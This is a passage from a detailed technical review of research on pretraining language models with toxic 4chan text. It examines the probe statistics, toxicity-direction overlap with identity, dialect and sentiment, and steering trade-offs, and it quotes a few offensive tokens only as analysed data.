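where σ is the standard error for a single head and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two heads. With σ = 1.4 and n = 384, independent heads (ρ = 0) give a standard error of 0.07 points. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.45, and the 95% interval would then run from about 0 to 1.8. The true correlation is unknown. Repeatedly drawing new samples of statements from the validation set and recalculating the average gain each time would give an interval that takes it into account.

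The published interval also doesn't fit the published p-value. Its width implies a standard error of 0.13 points, so the gain is seven standard errors from zero and p should be about one in a trillion. Li and colleagues don't name their test, but a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles would explain the mismatch, because its smallest nonzero p-value is 0.0002. Treating each model's 384 heads as independent samples, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points in accuracy, would give an interval about this narrow.

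The number of models is a more serious limit. The test compares the heads of one model with the heads of another, so at best it shows that these two models differ, as would two models trained on identical text from different seeds. If Li and colleagues had trained a second model at each dose and found a gap between seeds much smaller than 0.9 points, their result would be far more convincing. Some of their other measurements vary a lot from one dose to the next. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy is 58% with no toxic text, 50% at the 10% dose and 57% at 20%. An average over hundreds of probes should be steadier, but how much steadier is unknown.

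On the other hand, the average could understate the effect. Raters often disagree about ToxiGen statements, and if a tenth of the labels are wrong, a true gain of 1.15 points shows up as 0.9. More importantly, many heads probably have functions unrelated to toxicity, which dilutes the average. If only one head in ten improved, those heads would have gained about 9 points on average.

Li and colleagues interpret the extra high-accuracy heads as specialising in toxicity. However, a small gain in every head would also push more of them past any high threshold. Suppose the accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. About 9 of the 384 heads then lie more than 3.6 points above the average. If every head improves by 0.9 points, about 26 heads pass the same threshold, although none has specialised. A larger gain in the top heads than in the average head would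 be evidence of specialisation, but it would have to be measured on new statements, because choosing heads by their validation scores also favours those that scored well by chance.

Li and colleagues report head probes only for the 0% and 25% doses, yet steering later worked best at 10%. If probe accuracy kept rising from 10% to 25% while steering got worse, something besides accuracy must affect how easy a model is to steer. They also didn't measure entanglement in the OLMo models, although they claim in their abstract that it fell. To measure it, they would have needed the directions of other features in the same heads, for instance from probes for the 13 minority groups that ToxiGen covers.

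### Words near the toxicity direction

Li and colleagues also looked for the tokens closest to the toxicity direction. They trained new probes on the residual stream of every layer, this time with online comments from a 2018 Jigsaw dataset, and chose the layer with the most accurate probe. Each token has an output vector, which the model uses to score it as a possible next token, and they listed the 50 tokens whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe's weights. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and about 11 for the model pretrained with 4chan text, and took this as further evidence that the second model has a better overall grasp of toxicity.

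The lists they printed are very noisy. The clean model's list includes "includ", "WorldCat", "lava" and "Č", and the other model's includes "nearby", "Bool", "helm" and "uits". "Normal" appears in both. The six toxic tokens in the clean model's list are presumably "Sex", "Gay", "negro", "fool", "hate" and "Jap", though "Sex" and "Gay" aren't toxic in themselves.

It is hard to find eleven toxic words in the second list. It includes "Stupid", "Dick", "mock" and "demon", but the rest must be mild words such as "worse", "prison" and "dying", or "Jew" and "Jews", which name a group that people on the forum often attack. Counting only insults and slurs gives three for the clean model ("negro", "fool" and "Jap") and two for the other ("stupid" and "Dick"), which reverses the result. Even these are ambiguous, since "Dick" is also a name, "negro" is the Spanish word for black, and "Jap" may be a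 fragment of "Japan".

Even taken at face value, 6 and 11 out of 50 are too close to establish a difference. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.3. There is also no baseline. OLMo's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and even a random direction has 50 nearest ones. In 1,024 dimensions, their cosines with it would be only about 0.1, and most would be fragments, as in both published lists. A list for a random direction, or the cosines for the published lists, would show whether the toxicity directions do any better than a random one.

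The method is also weaker if the most accurate layer is in the middle of the model, where activations may not line up with the output vectors. Because of these problems, the token lists add almost nothing to the evidence from the head probes.

### Longer training and more varied text

Even if the gain in probe accuracy is real, it may not come from toxicity alone, because the 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan posts also add other content and make training 28% longer. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing models after equal numbers of training tokens. In that comparison, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% at the 20% dose, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. They probed the heads at the 25% dose, where general knowledge was about the same as in the clean model, so a general improvement in the model is a less likely explanation for the gain. But MMLU is a poor measure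 of a model's grasp of informal language, and they didn't repeat the head probes on the token-matched models.

The posts also add variety, since they are informal and argumentative, unlike much of C4, and many discuss the ethnic and religious minorities that appear in ToxiGen. A model could do better on ToxiGen by learning how people talk about these groups, hateful or not. Li and colleagues suggest that toxic text may add linguistic diversity that helps a model acquire general knowledge.

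Two more mixtures would help separate these explanations. One would replace the 4chan posts with 5.6 billion more tokens of C4, and the other would replace them with the same amount of civil forum text. If extra C4 raised probe accuracy as much as 4chan did, longer training would be enough to explain the gain. If only forum text did, variety would explain it. Researchers should be able to get the forum text by filtering toxic posts out of the 80 billion tokens from Reddit in OLMo's training corpus. The new runs would also need little compute by the standards of pretraining, since each original run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100s.

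*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used such controls to study a different question, how training on safety-related text affects a model's later refusals of harmful requests. The comparison model received 500 million tokens of ordinary web text in place of 500 million tokens of safety text. On one set of unsafe prompts, refusal erosion measured 51.2 for the web-text model and 35.7 for the safety-text model. The safety corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens, so repetition might have caused the difference. But a single pass through the corpus gave 35.3 over three seeds, which rules out repetition as the cause on this benchmark. Li and colleagues have no comparable way to attribute the gain in probe accuracy to toxic content.

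### The limits of probing

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on what it has learned as well as on what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish the two. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

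A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe with such low selectivity may have relied on spurious features. The linear probes that Li and colleagues used are less prone to this problem.

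The two OLMo models differ by 0.9 points in accuracy, and differences this small can mislead even with linear probes. Hewitt and Liang found that probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 compared with 26.0). They suggested that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which helps a probe without giving it any information about grammar. The 0.6-point gap therefore didn't show which layer represented parts of speech better.

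A control for the ToxiGen probes needs labels that depend on something shared by the training and validation statements. If each statement got its own random label, memorising the labels would not help on the validation set, because no statement is in both sets, and accuracy would be close to chance for both models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning lets the model recover the right answer. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the step. One control gave all activations from the same step the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each step. The probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases.

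In ToxiGen, the recurring element is the minority group, so researchers could give each of the 13 groups a random label and train the same head probes to predict it. If 4chan text also raised accuracy on this task by a point, the activations would probably have become more informative about which group a statement mentions, and the gain on toxicity would be less impressive.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks of this kind. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in Hewitt and Liang's control, so the best solution is a lookup table, unlike in a real language task. Random labels for groups would have the same flaw. A single probe's selectivity would then mean little, but a change in selectivity between the clean and the toxic-pretrained model would still be informative.

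Even high selectivity would not show whether the model uses the information a probe finds, a problem behind much of the work that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. A linear probe on BERT's activations was 85% accurate at predicting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then trained a series of probes, removing from the activations the direction each one used, until no linear probe could do better than that baseline. BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%.

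Removing parts of speech in the same way lowered it from 94% to 62%, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. BERT therefore depended on parts of speech. Probes could read both properties well, so their accuracy would not have revealed the contrast. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal across the six properties they tested, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

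The result depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in those experiments. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing information about where phrases begin or end lowered accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than removing random directions. Similarly, probes on text that a model reads don't show whether it uses the toxicity direction when it writes.

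*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), which reproduced the main pattern of these results, sets out four conditions for saying that a model uses a property. The activations must contain the property, removing it must hurt performance, removing the same amount of random information must hurt performance less, and restoring the property must largely restore performance. Li and colleagues' head probes address only the first condition. Their yes-or-no test comes closer to showing use, because a model that answers correctly must use some information about the text's toxicity. But it doesn't show that the model uses the directions the probes found, or that it uses them when it generates text.

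## What toxicity directions overlap with

Li and colleagues claim that pretraining on toxic text separates toxicity from other features, but they measured overlap only in a toy transformer. Other researchers studied existing models, including GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, and found that the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer and that some features behind it also matter for other concepts. None of them varied the pretraining data, so their results can't show whether the overlap comes from too little exposure to toxic text. It could also come from real correlations in the training text, or from the examples and labels researchers used to find the direction.

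### Where toxicity is in the network

In the main early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2's last layer, then searched the model's weights for vectors that point in a similar direction. They found them in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. An MLP adds many fixed "value vectors" to the residual stream, each in an amount that depends on the input. The value vectors that promote toxic words had most of their effect in the later layers, and subtracting them made GPT-2's output less toxic.

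Lee, Bai and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The output became less toxic, but the toxic vectors remained. All the model's weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values, and many tiny changes together kept the activations away from the regions that trigger toxic output. This result partly inspired Li and colleagues, who reasoned that if later training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might as well strengthen it during pretraining.

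Toxic directions in GPT-2 don't always correspond to toxic words. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) lists the words closest to the main toxic direction in several layers. In layer 14 they are all profanities, but layer 3 also has "kittens" and layer 13 has "dragon". The first layer has "Painter" and "favour", and the last has "and" and "the". The benign words could indicate overlap, but in early layers they could also appear because comparing a direction with output words works poorly that far from the output.

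The location varies among newer models. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) studied five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts through each model, averaged the activations for each set, and summed the absolute differences between the two averages in each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest differences were in the MLPs of layers 1 to 5, with further large differences in the last layers. A second method, based on how strongly toxic and neutral inputs affect the model's gradients, pointed to the early layers of TinyLlama but to layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. Their claim that toxicity is mostly in early MLP layers therefore doesn't fit all five models.

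A layer can also score highly just because its activations are large. Comparing two random sets of neutral prompts in the same way would give a baseline for each layer. Beniwal and Singh also conclude that a small group of neurons dominates within the high-scoring layers. They define toxic neurons as the 10% with the largest differences. Even if the differences followed a normal distribution, that 10% would account for 26% of the total, so only a share well above 26% would be evidence of concentration.

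In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues located toxicity by translating activations into predicted words and looking for toxic ones. In a model with 8 billion parameters, five attention heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic signal detected in the heads. The researchers also compared six types of component, including MLP inputs and outputs. MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, yet editing them reduced the model's toxic output the most. Across the six types, the rank correlation between detected toxicity and the effect of editing was −0.43, but with only six points, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

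These results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods measure different things. A model could detect a slur in its first layer and carry that information through the middle layers, with the information affecting its choice of words only in the last few layers. But the results suggest that Li and colleagues may have missed much of how their models represent toxicity, because their accuracy comparison and steering covered only attention heads.

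### Directions that change from layer to layer

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their weights. Adjacent layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had cosine similarities below 0.5, especially in the early layers. Directions in the late layers were more similar to each other. Atil and colleagues concluded that the toxicity direction rotates substantially across layers. If so, toxicity doesn't have a single level of entanglement with other features, and researchers would have to measure the overlap at each layer.

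Two probes can have low cosine similarity even if the feature's direction hasn't changed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* describes ten toxicity probes for the same layer of Gemma-3-1B, each trained on a different set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between them was only 0.25. In a space of more than 1,000 dimensions, many different directions can separate 500 examples about equally well.

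This noise affects every measurement of overlap. Suppose each probe is the true toxicity direction plus a random error, and has a cosine of r with the true direction. Two such probes have an expected cosine of r², so a value of 0.25 means that r is 0.5. For probes of two different features with independent errors,

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × r₁ × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between each probe and the feature it is supposed to find. If both are 0.5, a true cosine of 0.8 comes out as 0.2. Noisy probes can therefore make toxicity look much less entangled than it is. Averaging helps: the mean of the ten Gemma probes would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the true direction, if their errors are independent.

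Atil and colleagues don't report how similar two probes at the same layer are, so noise could explain part of the rotation. A probe's weights also depend on which other features are active. In the two-dimensional example with toxicity and sport, the best probe is (0.6, −0.8), because its score must not depend on sport. If no text were about sport, the probe could use toxicity's own direction, (1, 0). The cosine between these two probes is 0.6, although toxicity has the same direction in both cases. Probes at two layers can differ in the same way if a benign feature is strong in one layer and weak in the other.

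Some of the rotation is probably real, since it also occurs with another concept and another method. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) used directions that contrast self-harm text with other text, rather than a trained probe's weights. Directions in adjacent layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, while directions from the first third of each network had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38 with those from the last third.

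Atil and colleagues also found that toxicity is spread over many dimensions. The weights of their probe at layer 11 were centred near zero and ranged from about −0.45 to 0.45, and no small group of dimensions dominated. This is partly because they penalised large weights, which encourages a probe to use many small ones. A random direction would look similar. More importantly, a direction can use every dimension without overlapping with another feature. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both use two dimensions equally but are at right angles. The spread of the weights therefore isn't evidence of entanglement, though it is a reason to expect little from editing single neurons.

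### Features shared with truthfulness, reasoning and sentiment

A probe can show that toxicity is readable from a model's activations, but not how the model computes this information. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced this computation for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to approximate their output with only a few features active at a time. These features are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, the researchers worked backwards from the probe's score to find the features that contributed to it.

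Palit and colleagues took their toxicity examples from ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites. They say that the pairs isolate harmful intent because the topic stays the same. The probe was 90% accurate at layer 22, where its score rose most sharply, but two features in the first layer already predicted much of the score. One responds to insults about intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. Polite rewrites usually remove the swear words, so a probe can do well by detecting profanity. A direction trained on ParaDetox may therefore differ from one trained on ToxiGen, which has almost no profanity.

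A few features contributed to more than one concept. One feature, which Palit and colleagues think marks well-formed analytic language, lowered the toxicity score and raised the reasoning score. Two others, apparently linked to neutral, factual statements, lowered toxicity and raised truthfulness. This suggests that the toxicity direction partly overlaps with a formal style of writing.

The evidence for these shared features is limited. Palit and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from only 100 prompts, using 100 features at once, so the effect of any single feature is very uncertain. The overlap could also come from the choice of texts. If polite rewrites are more formal than the originals, a feature for formal language will be associated with lower toxicity even if the two are unrelated in the model. The features' labels are also uncertain. The feature labeled as representing expletives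 was active on 87 of 100 film reviews, equally for positive and negative ones, so it must respond to something broader than expletives and slurs, or to several unrelated things.

Palit and colleagues also compared the features behind the toxicity score with those that determine the next word. On average, about 190 features contributed only to the toxicity score, and about 166 contributed to both. Removing the toxicity-only features lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next word. Removing the shared features lowered it to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. Almost half of the features behind the toxicity score therefore also help to predict text, so steering against toxicity could impair that prediction.

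The paper doesn't report how much the original toxicity direction overlaps with the other three. It applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its projection onto the earlier ones, and reports that the largest remaining cosine was 0.069. It presents this as evidence that the concepts are naturally almost at right angles. But the procedure removes overlap no matter how large it was, and would also reduce the cosine of 0.8 between toxicity and sport to zero. The cosines from before this step would have been more informative.

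### Three causes of overlap

Even an accurate cosine doesn't explain why two features overlap. Li and colleagues attribute the overlap to interference from scarce exposure. Another possible cause is correlation in the training text. A model may represent toxicity near anger, or near mentions of a minority group, because toxicity often occurs with them and one helps predict the other. In Prieto and colleagues' work, the features for months and seasons overlap for this reason.

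The overlap may also be an artefact of the probe's examples or labels. Researchers often estimate a direction by subtracting the average activation for benign texts from the average for toxic ones. Let t be the model's own direction for toxicity, and g its direction for mentions of a group. If toxic examples mention the group more often than benign ones, the result is

d = t + Δg

where Δ is the difference between the two shares, assuming for simplicity that the model represents each feature with a strength of 1. If t and g are at right angles, the cosine between d and g is Δ/√(1 + Δ²). For instance, if 60% of the toxic examples and 10% of the benign ones mention the group, Δ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.45. The model keeps the two features completely separate, and all of the measured overlap comes from the choice of examples.

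#### Identity terms and dialect

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) found that, in a set of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned being gay. Adding harmless text with the same identity terms to the training data reduced these errors.

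A language model can pick up the imbalance from its pretraining text, and a probe can pick it up from its training examples. ToxiGen's balance across groups should prevent the imbalance in a probe's training examples, but it applies to the prompts given to GPT-3, and raters didn't always give the resulting text the label that the prompt was meant to produce. If raters judge statements about some groups more harshly, the human labels that Li and colleagues used could bring back some of the imbalance.

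Labels can be biased even when the examples are well chosen. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators in several widely used datasets tended to rate tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect.

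Suppose 10% of texts are in the dialect, and 10% of texts are truly toxic both in the dialect and outside it, but annotators label 20% of the dialect texts toxic and 10% of the rest. The dialect then makes up 18% of the texts labelled toxic and 9% of those labelled benign. By the calculation above, this gives the toxicity direction a cosine of roughly 0.1 with dialect. This overlap is small, but it would appear in every model, whatever its pretraining data.

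This kind of overlap has consequences for detoxification. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that several detoxification methods made language models worse at handling text, especially African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced this disparity to spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets the methods used. They measured the models' output rather than their activations, so the result doesn't show how models represent toxicity and dialect internally.

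#### Anger and other emotions

The cosine between two directions can depend heavily on the comparison texts used to compute them. *The Pain Axis* (2026) computed one direction for pain by subtracting the average activation for a set of control texts, which included sentences about fear and negative emotion. This direction had an average cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. With a neutral baseline for all the directions, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

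How much a toxicity direction overlaps with anger presumably depends on the benign texts used to compute it. If they include plenty of angry but civil complaints, subtracting their representations removes most of what toxicity and anger have in common. The direction will include anger, informality and much else if the benign texts are encyclopedia articles. A published cosine similarity between toxicity and sentiment directions would therefore mean little without a description of the benign texts.

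Recent measurements of overlap with identity and dialect are harder to find. None of the studies described above reports the cosine between a toxicity direction and a direction for a minority group or dialect. The token lists that Li and colleagues published are too noisy to show whether such directions overlap.

### What more toxic text would change

Adding toxic text may reduce interference, but its effect on correlated features depends on what the text is about. Posts on the 4chan board that Li and colleagues used often attack ethnic and religious minorities. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of C4 passages and 10% of 4chan passages mention a certain group. At the highest dose, where 4chan makes up 22% of the tokens, about three quarters of the group's mentions would come from 4chan. The model would then see the group mostly in hostile contexts, and could learn to represent the group and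 toxicity with similar directions.

Steering away from toxicity could then also steer the model away from mentioning the group. On ToxiGen, whose prompts are about minority groups, a model could score as less toxic partly because it changes the subject. Stronger entanglement might therefore look like better detoxification. A developer could try to prevent the entanglement by adding benign text about the same groups, much as Dixon and colleagues did for classifiers.

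Li and colleagues' twelve models would be well suited to separating the three causes because they were trained on the same clean text with different amounts of 4chan text. Researchers could find directions in each model for toxicity, negative sentiment, the groups in ToxiGen, and an unrelated topic such as sport. As the share of 4chan text grows, the cosine similarity between the toxicity direction and each of the others should change differently depending on the cause.

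| Cause of the overlap | Sport | Negative sentiment | Groups that 4chan attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce exposure | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Correlation in the training text | Stays near zero | Stays high | Rises |
| Probe's examples or labels | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The cosine with a group could stay level because interference falls while correlation rises. Sport is a useful comparison because it has no obvious connection with toxicity. If the cosine with sport falls but the cosine with a group doesn't, correlation has probably offset the benefit of exposure. Training additional models on toxic text that attacks no particular group would test this more directly. To check for artefacts, researchers could keep the models fixed and train new probes on differently balanced examples or on labels from other annotators. Any change in the cosines would then come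 from the probes.

The comparison would also have to allow for noise. If toxic pretraining makes the toxicity signal cleaner, toxicity probes become more accurate, and their measured cosines with other features rise even if the true overlap stays the same. For example, suppose the cosine between two independently trained toxicity probes goes from 0.25 to 0.36. Its square root, r, estimates the cosine between a probe and the true toxicity direction, so r goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and every measured cosine with another feature rises by a fifth. Researchers could correct for this by training two probes for each feature on separate halves of the data, estimating r for each feature, and dividing each measured cosine by the r values of both features.

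The choice of features also matters, because Li and colleagues' entanglement measure takes the largest cosine, which tends to grow as researchers add features. In a head with 64 dimensions, the largest of 13 cosines with random directions would typically be about 0.24. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same features and report every cosine, not only the largest.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Li and colleagues have suitable models but didn't report these cosines for them. Palit and colleagues had directions for both toxicity and sentiment, but in models whose pretraining data they didn't control. Atil and colleagues worked with Olmo3-7B, an open model with published training data, but reported the probe directions only for Llama.

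## Steering models pretrained on different amounts of toxic text

Li and colleagues' entanglement claim implies that steering a model away from toxicity should disturb other features less when toxicity's direction overlaps less with theirs. When they tested this, the steered model pretrained with 10% 4chan text was far less toxic than the steered model pretrained on clean text. But strong steering also damaged it more, and when both models were equally damaged, its advantage almost disappeared on one of the two test sets.

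### How an overlap turns into damage

Let t be toxicity's direction and s the direction of some other feature, both of length 1, with cosine c = s · t. The model's reading of the other feature is the dot product of s with the activation h. Adding a vector of length a along t changes that reading to

s · (h + at) = s · h + ac

Steering changes the toxicity reading by *a* and the other feature's reading by *a* times the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions. When steering away from toxicity, *a* is negative, but the sizes of both changes stay the same.

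Lowering the toxicity reading by 10 units moves the other reading by 8 if the cosine is 0.8, which is about the average in the Markov-chain transformer. The other reading moves by 4.3 if the cosine is 0.43, which Li and colleagues give as the lowest possible average for that transformer.

The difference in damage should be larger still. Training has already brought a model's predictions close to the best it can make, so a small push does little damage, and the damage grows with the square of the push. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved this for a simplified language model and found the same U-shaped loss curve around zero in eleven real ones. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derived a similar rule, in which the desired behaviour improves in proportion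 to the length of the added vector while helpfulness falls with its square. If damage grows with the square of the push, reducing the cosine from 0.8 to 0.43 reduces the damage through that feature to (0.43/0.8)², or 29% of its previous level, for the same change in toxicity.

That calculation covers only one feature, but steering disturbs every feature that overlaps with toxicity. A smaller maximum cosine doesn't guarantee a smaller sum of squared cosines. A feature with a cosine of 0.43 with each of 11 others would have a sum of about 2, while a feature whose only overlap is a cosine of 0.8 would have a sum of 0.64. The damage depends on how much toxicity overlaps with the features the model needs for ordinary text, and the entanglement measure doesn't capture this.

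Pretraining on more toxic text may also leave some overlaps between the representations of toxicity and other concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives toxicity and sentiment as a likely example, since toxic text is usually negative. If these overlap, steering a model away from toxicity would also make its writing more positive, whatever data it was pretrained on.

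Experiments support the formula only near the place where researchers add the vector. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) changed embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They moved a word such as "winter" along one scale, for example towards "beautiful", and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". Across 28 such scales, the side effect on the second scale grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. This effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

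In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added vectors about halfway through three models and scored the resulting text for 67 behaviours. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The formula is exact at the layer where the vector is added, but later layers transform the change before it reaches the output. So even if toxic pretraining lowers toxicity's cosines, the damage may not fall as much as the formula implies.

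### Inference-time intervention, step by step

To steer their models, Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention (ITI), which three of the four had helped to develop for a different purpose. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced it to make models answer questions more truthfully. Applied to toxicity, it works as follows:

1. Train one linear probe per attention head on labelled statements, and measure each probe's accuracy on held-out ones.
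2. Rank the 384 heads by accuracy and keep the best 30.
3. For each of those heads, take a direction θ of length 1 that points from toxic to benign.
4. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
5. For every token the model generates, add ασθ to the head's output, where α is the steering strength.

Li and colleagues used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). The factor σ adapts the shift to each head, since the same shift could overwhelm a head with small outputs and barely affect one with large outputs.

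θ is usually either the probe's weights or the difference between the average outputs for the two classes. In the original tests on LLaMA-7B, steering with the difference between averages gave 45% truthful answers, compared with 36% for the probe weights and 32% without steering. It also worsened next-token prediction more, raising the cross-entropy loss (the average penalty for those predictions) from 2.16 to 2.41, while the probe weights raised it only to 2.21. Li and colleagues don't specify which they used for toxicity.

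Steering only a few heads also worked better than steering all of them. Li, Patel and colleagues got 37% truthful answers when they steered every head. They tuned each method to its own best strength.

The term ITI adds to the heads' outputs doesn't depend on the text. Each layer multiplies these outputs by fixed matrices and adds the results to the residual stream, so ITI amounts to adding one constant vector per layer. The damage therefore comes from overlap between this combined vector and the features in the residual stream, which can differ from the overlap inside a single head.

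Even the weak setting shifts each head's output a lot. If a probe separates two equal-sized, normally distributed groups with 75% accuracy, their averages are about 1.1σ apart. A strength of 4 would then move the head's output 3.6 times the distance from the toxic average to the benign one, and a strength of 12 would move it almost 11 times that distance.

### Toxicity and loss at each strength

Li and colleagues used Perspective to score the models' completions from 0 to 100, and measured the models' loss on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages.

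| Steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak (4) | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium (8) | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong (12) | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

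Without steering, the model pretrained with 10% toxic text is more toxic than the clean model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering makes it the less toxic of the two. Its ToxiGen score falls by 33 points, compared with 5 for the clean model, and its RealToxicityPrompts score falls by 26 points, compared with 6. The loss rises by 0.03 in both models, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 3%. This is the study's best evidence that toxic pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove, because steering reduces toxicity four to six times as much for the same increase in loss.

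The 10% model starts from a higher score, so it has more room to fall. A theory by Wolf and colleagues offers a way to account for this. It predicts that the guaranteed effect of steering follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest when a model's outputs are evenly split between good and bad. The curve becomes a straight line on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of bad outputs.

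Treating Perspective scores as probabilities gives a rough comparison, though they aren't really probabilities. Weak steering lowers the log-odds of toxicity on ToxiGen by 0.2 in the clean model and 1.6 in the 10% model, and on RealToxicityPrompts by 0.3 and 1.2. The difference in starting scores therefore explains little of the gap between the two models.

### Comparing the models at equal loss

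At higher strengths, the loss rises faster in the 10% model, so comparing the two models at the same strength favours the 10% model. A developer would more likely decide how much loss to accept and then compare the models' toxicity at that level. The table below compares them this way, with a tilde marking values linearly interpolated between the two nearest measurements.

| Loss | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
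|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | ~34.5 | 16.25 | ~23.8 | 20.09 |
| 2.72 | 28.31 | ~13.4 | 20.41 | ~18.1 |
| 2.85 | ~21.4 | 8.19 | ~14.7 | 14.28 |
| 2.88 | 19.82 | ~7.8 | 13.33 | ~13.7 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model is clearly better at every steering strength. With weak steering, its toxicity score falls to 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model's score falls only to 19.82 even with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88.

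On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage is about 4 points at a loss of 2.65 and nearly vanishes at higher losses. Medium steering gives the 10% model a score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering gives the clean model 13.33 at 2.88. Differences this small could easily be noise. If scores for single completions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two averages over 3,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.6, not counting variation between training runs. Li and colleagues' claim of a better trade-off therefore holds on ToxiGen at all the strengths they tested, but on RealToxicityPrompts only for fairly gentle steering.

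Results may differ between the datasets because Li and colleagues fitted the steering directions to ToxiGen, so the directions may work less well on the more overt abuse in RealToxicityPrompts. Repeating the steering with probes trained on ordinary abusive comments would show whether the advantage depends on the training examples.

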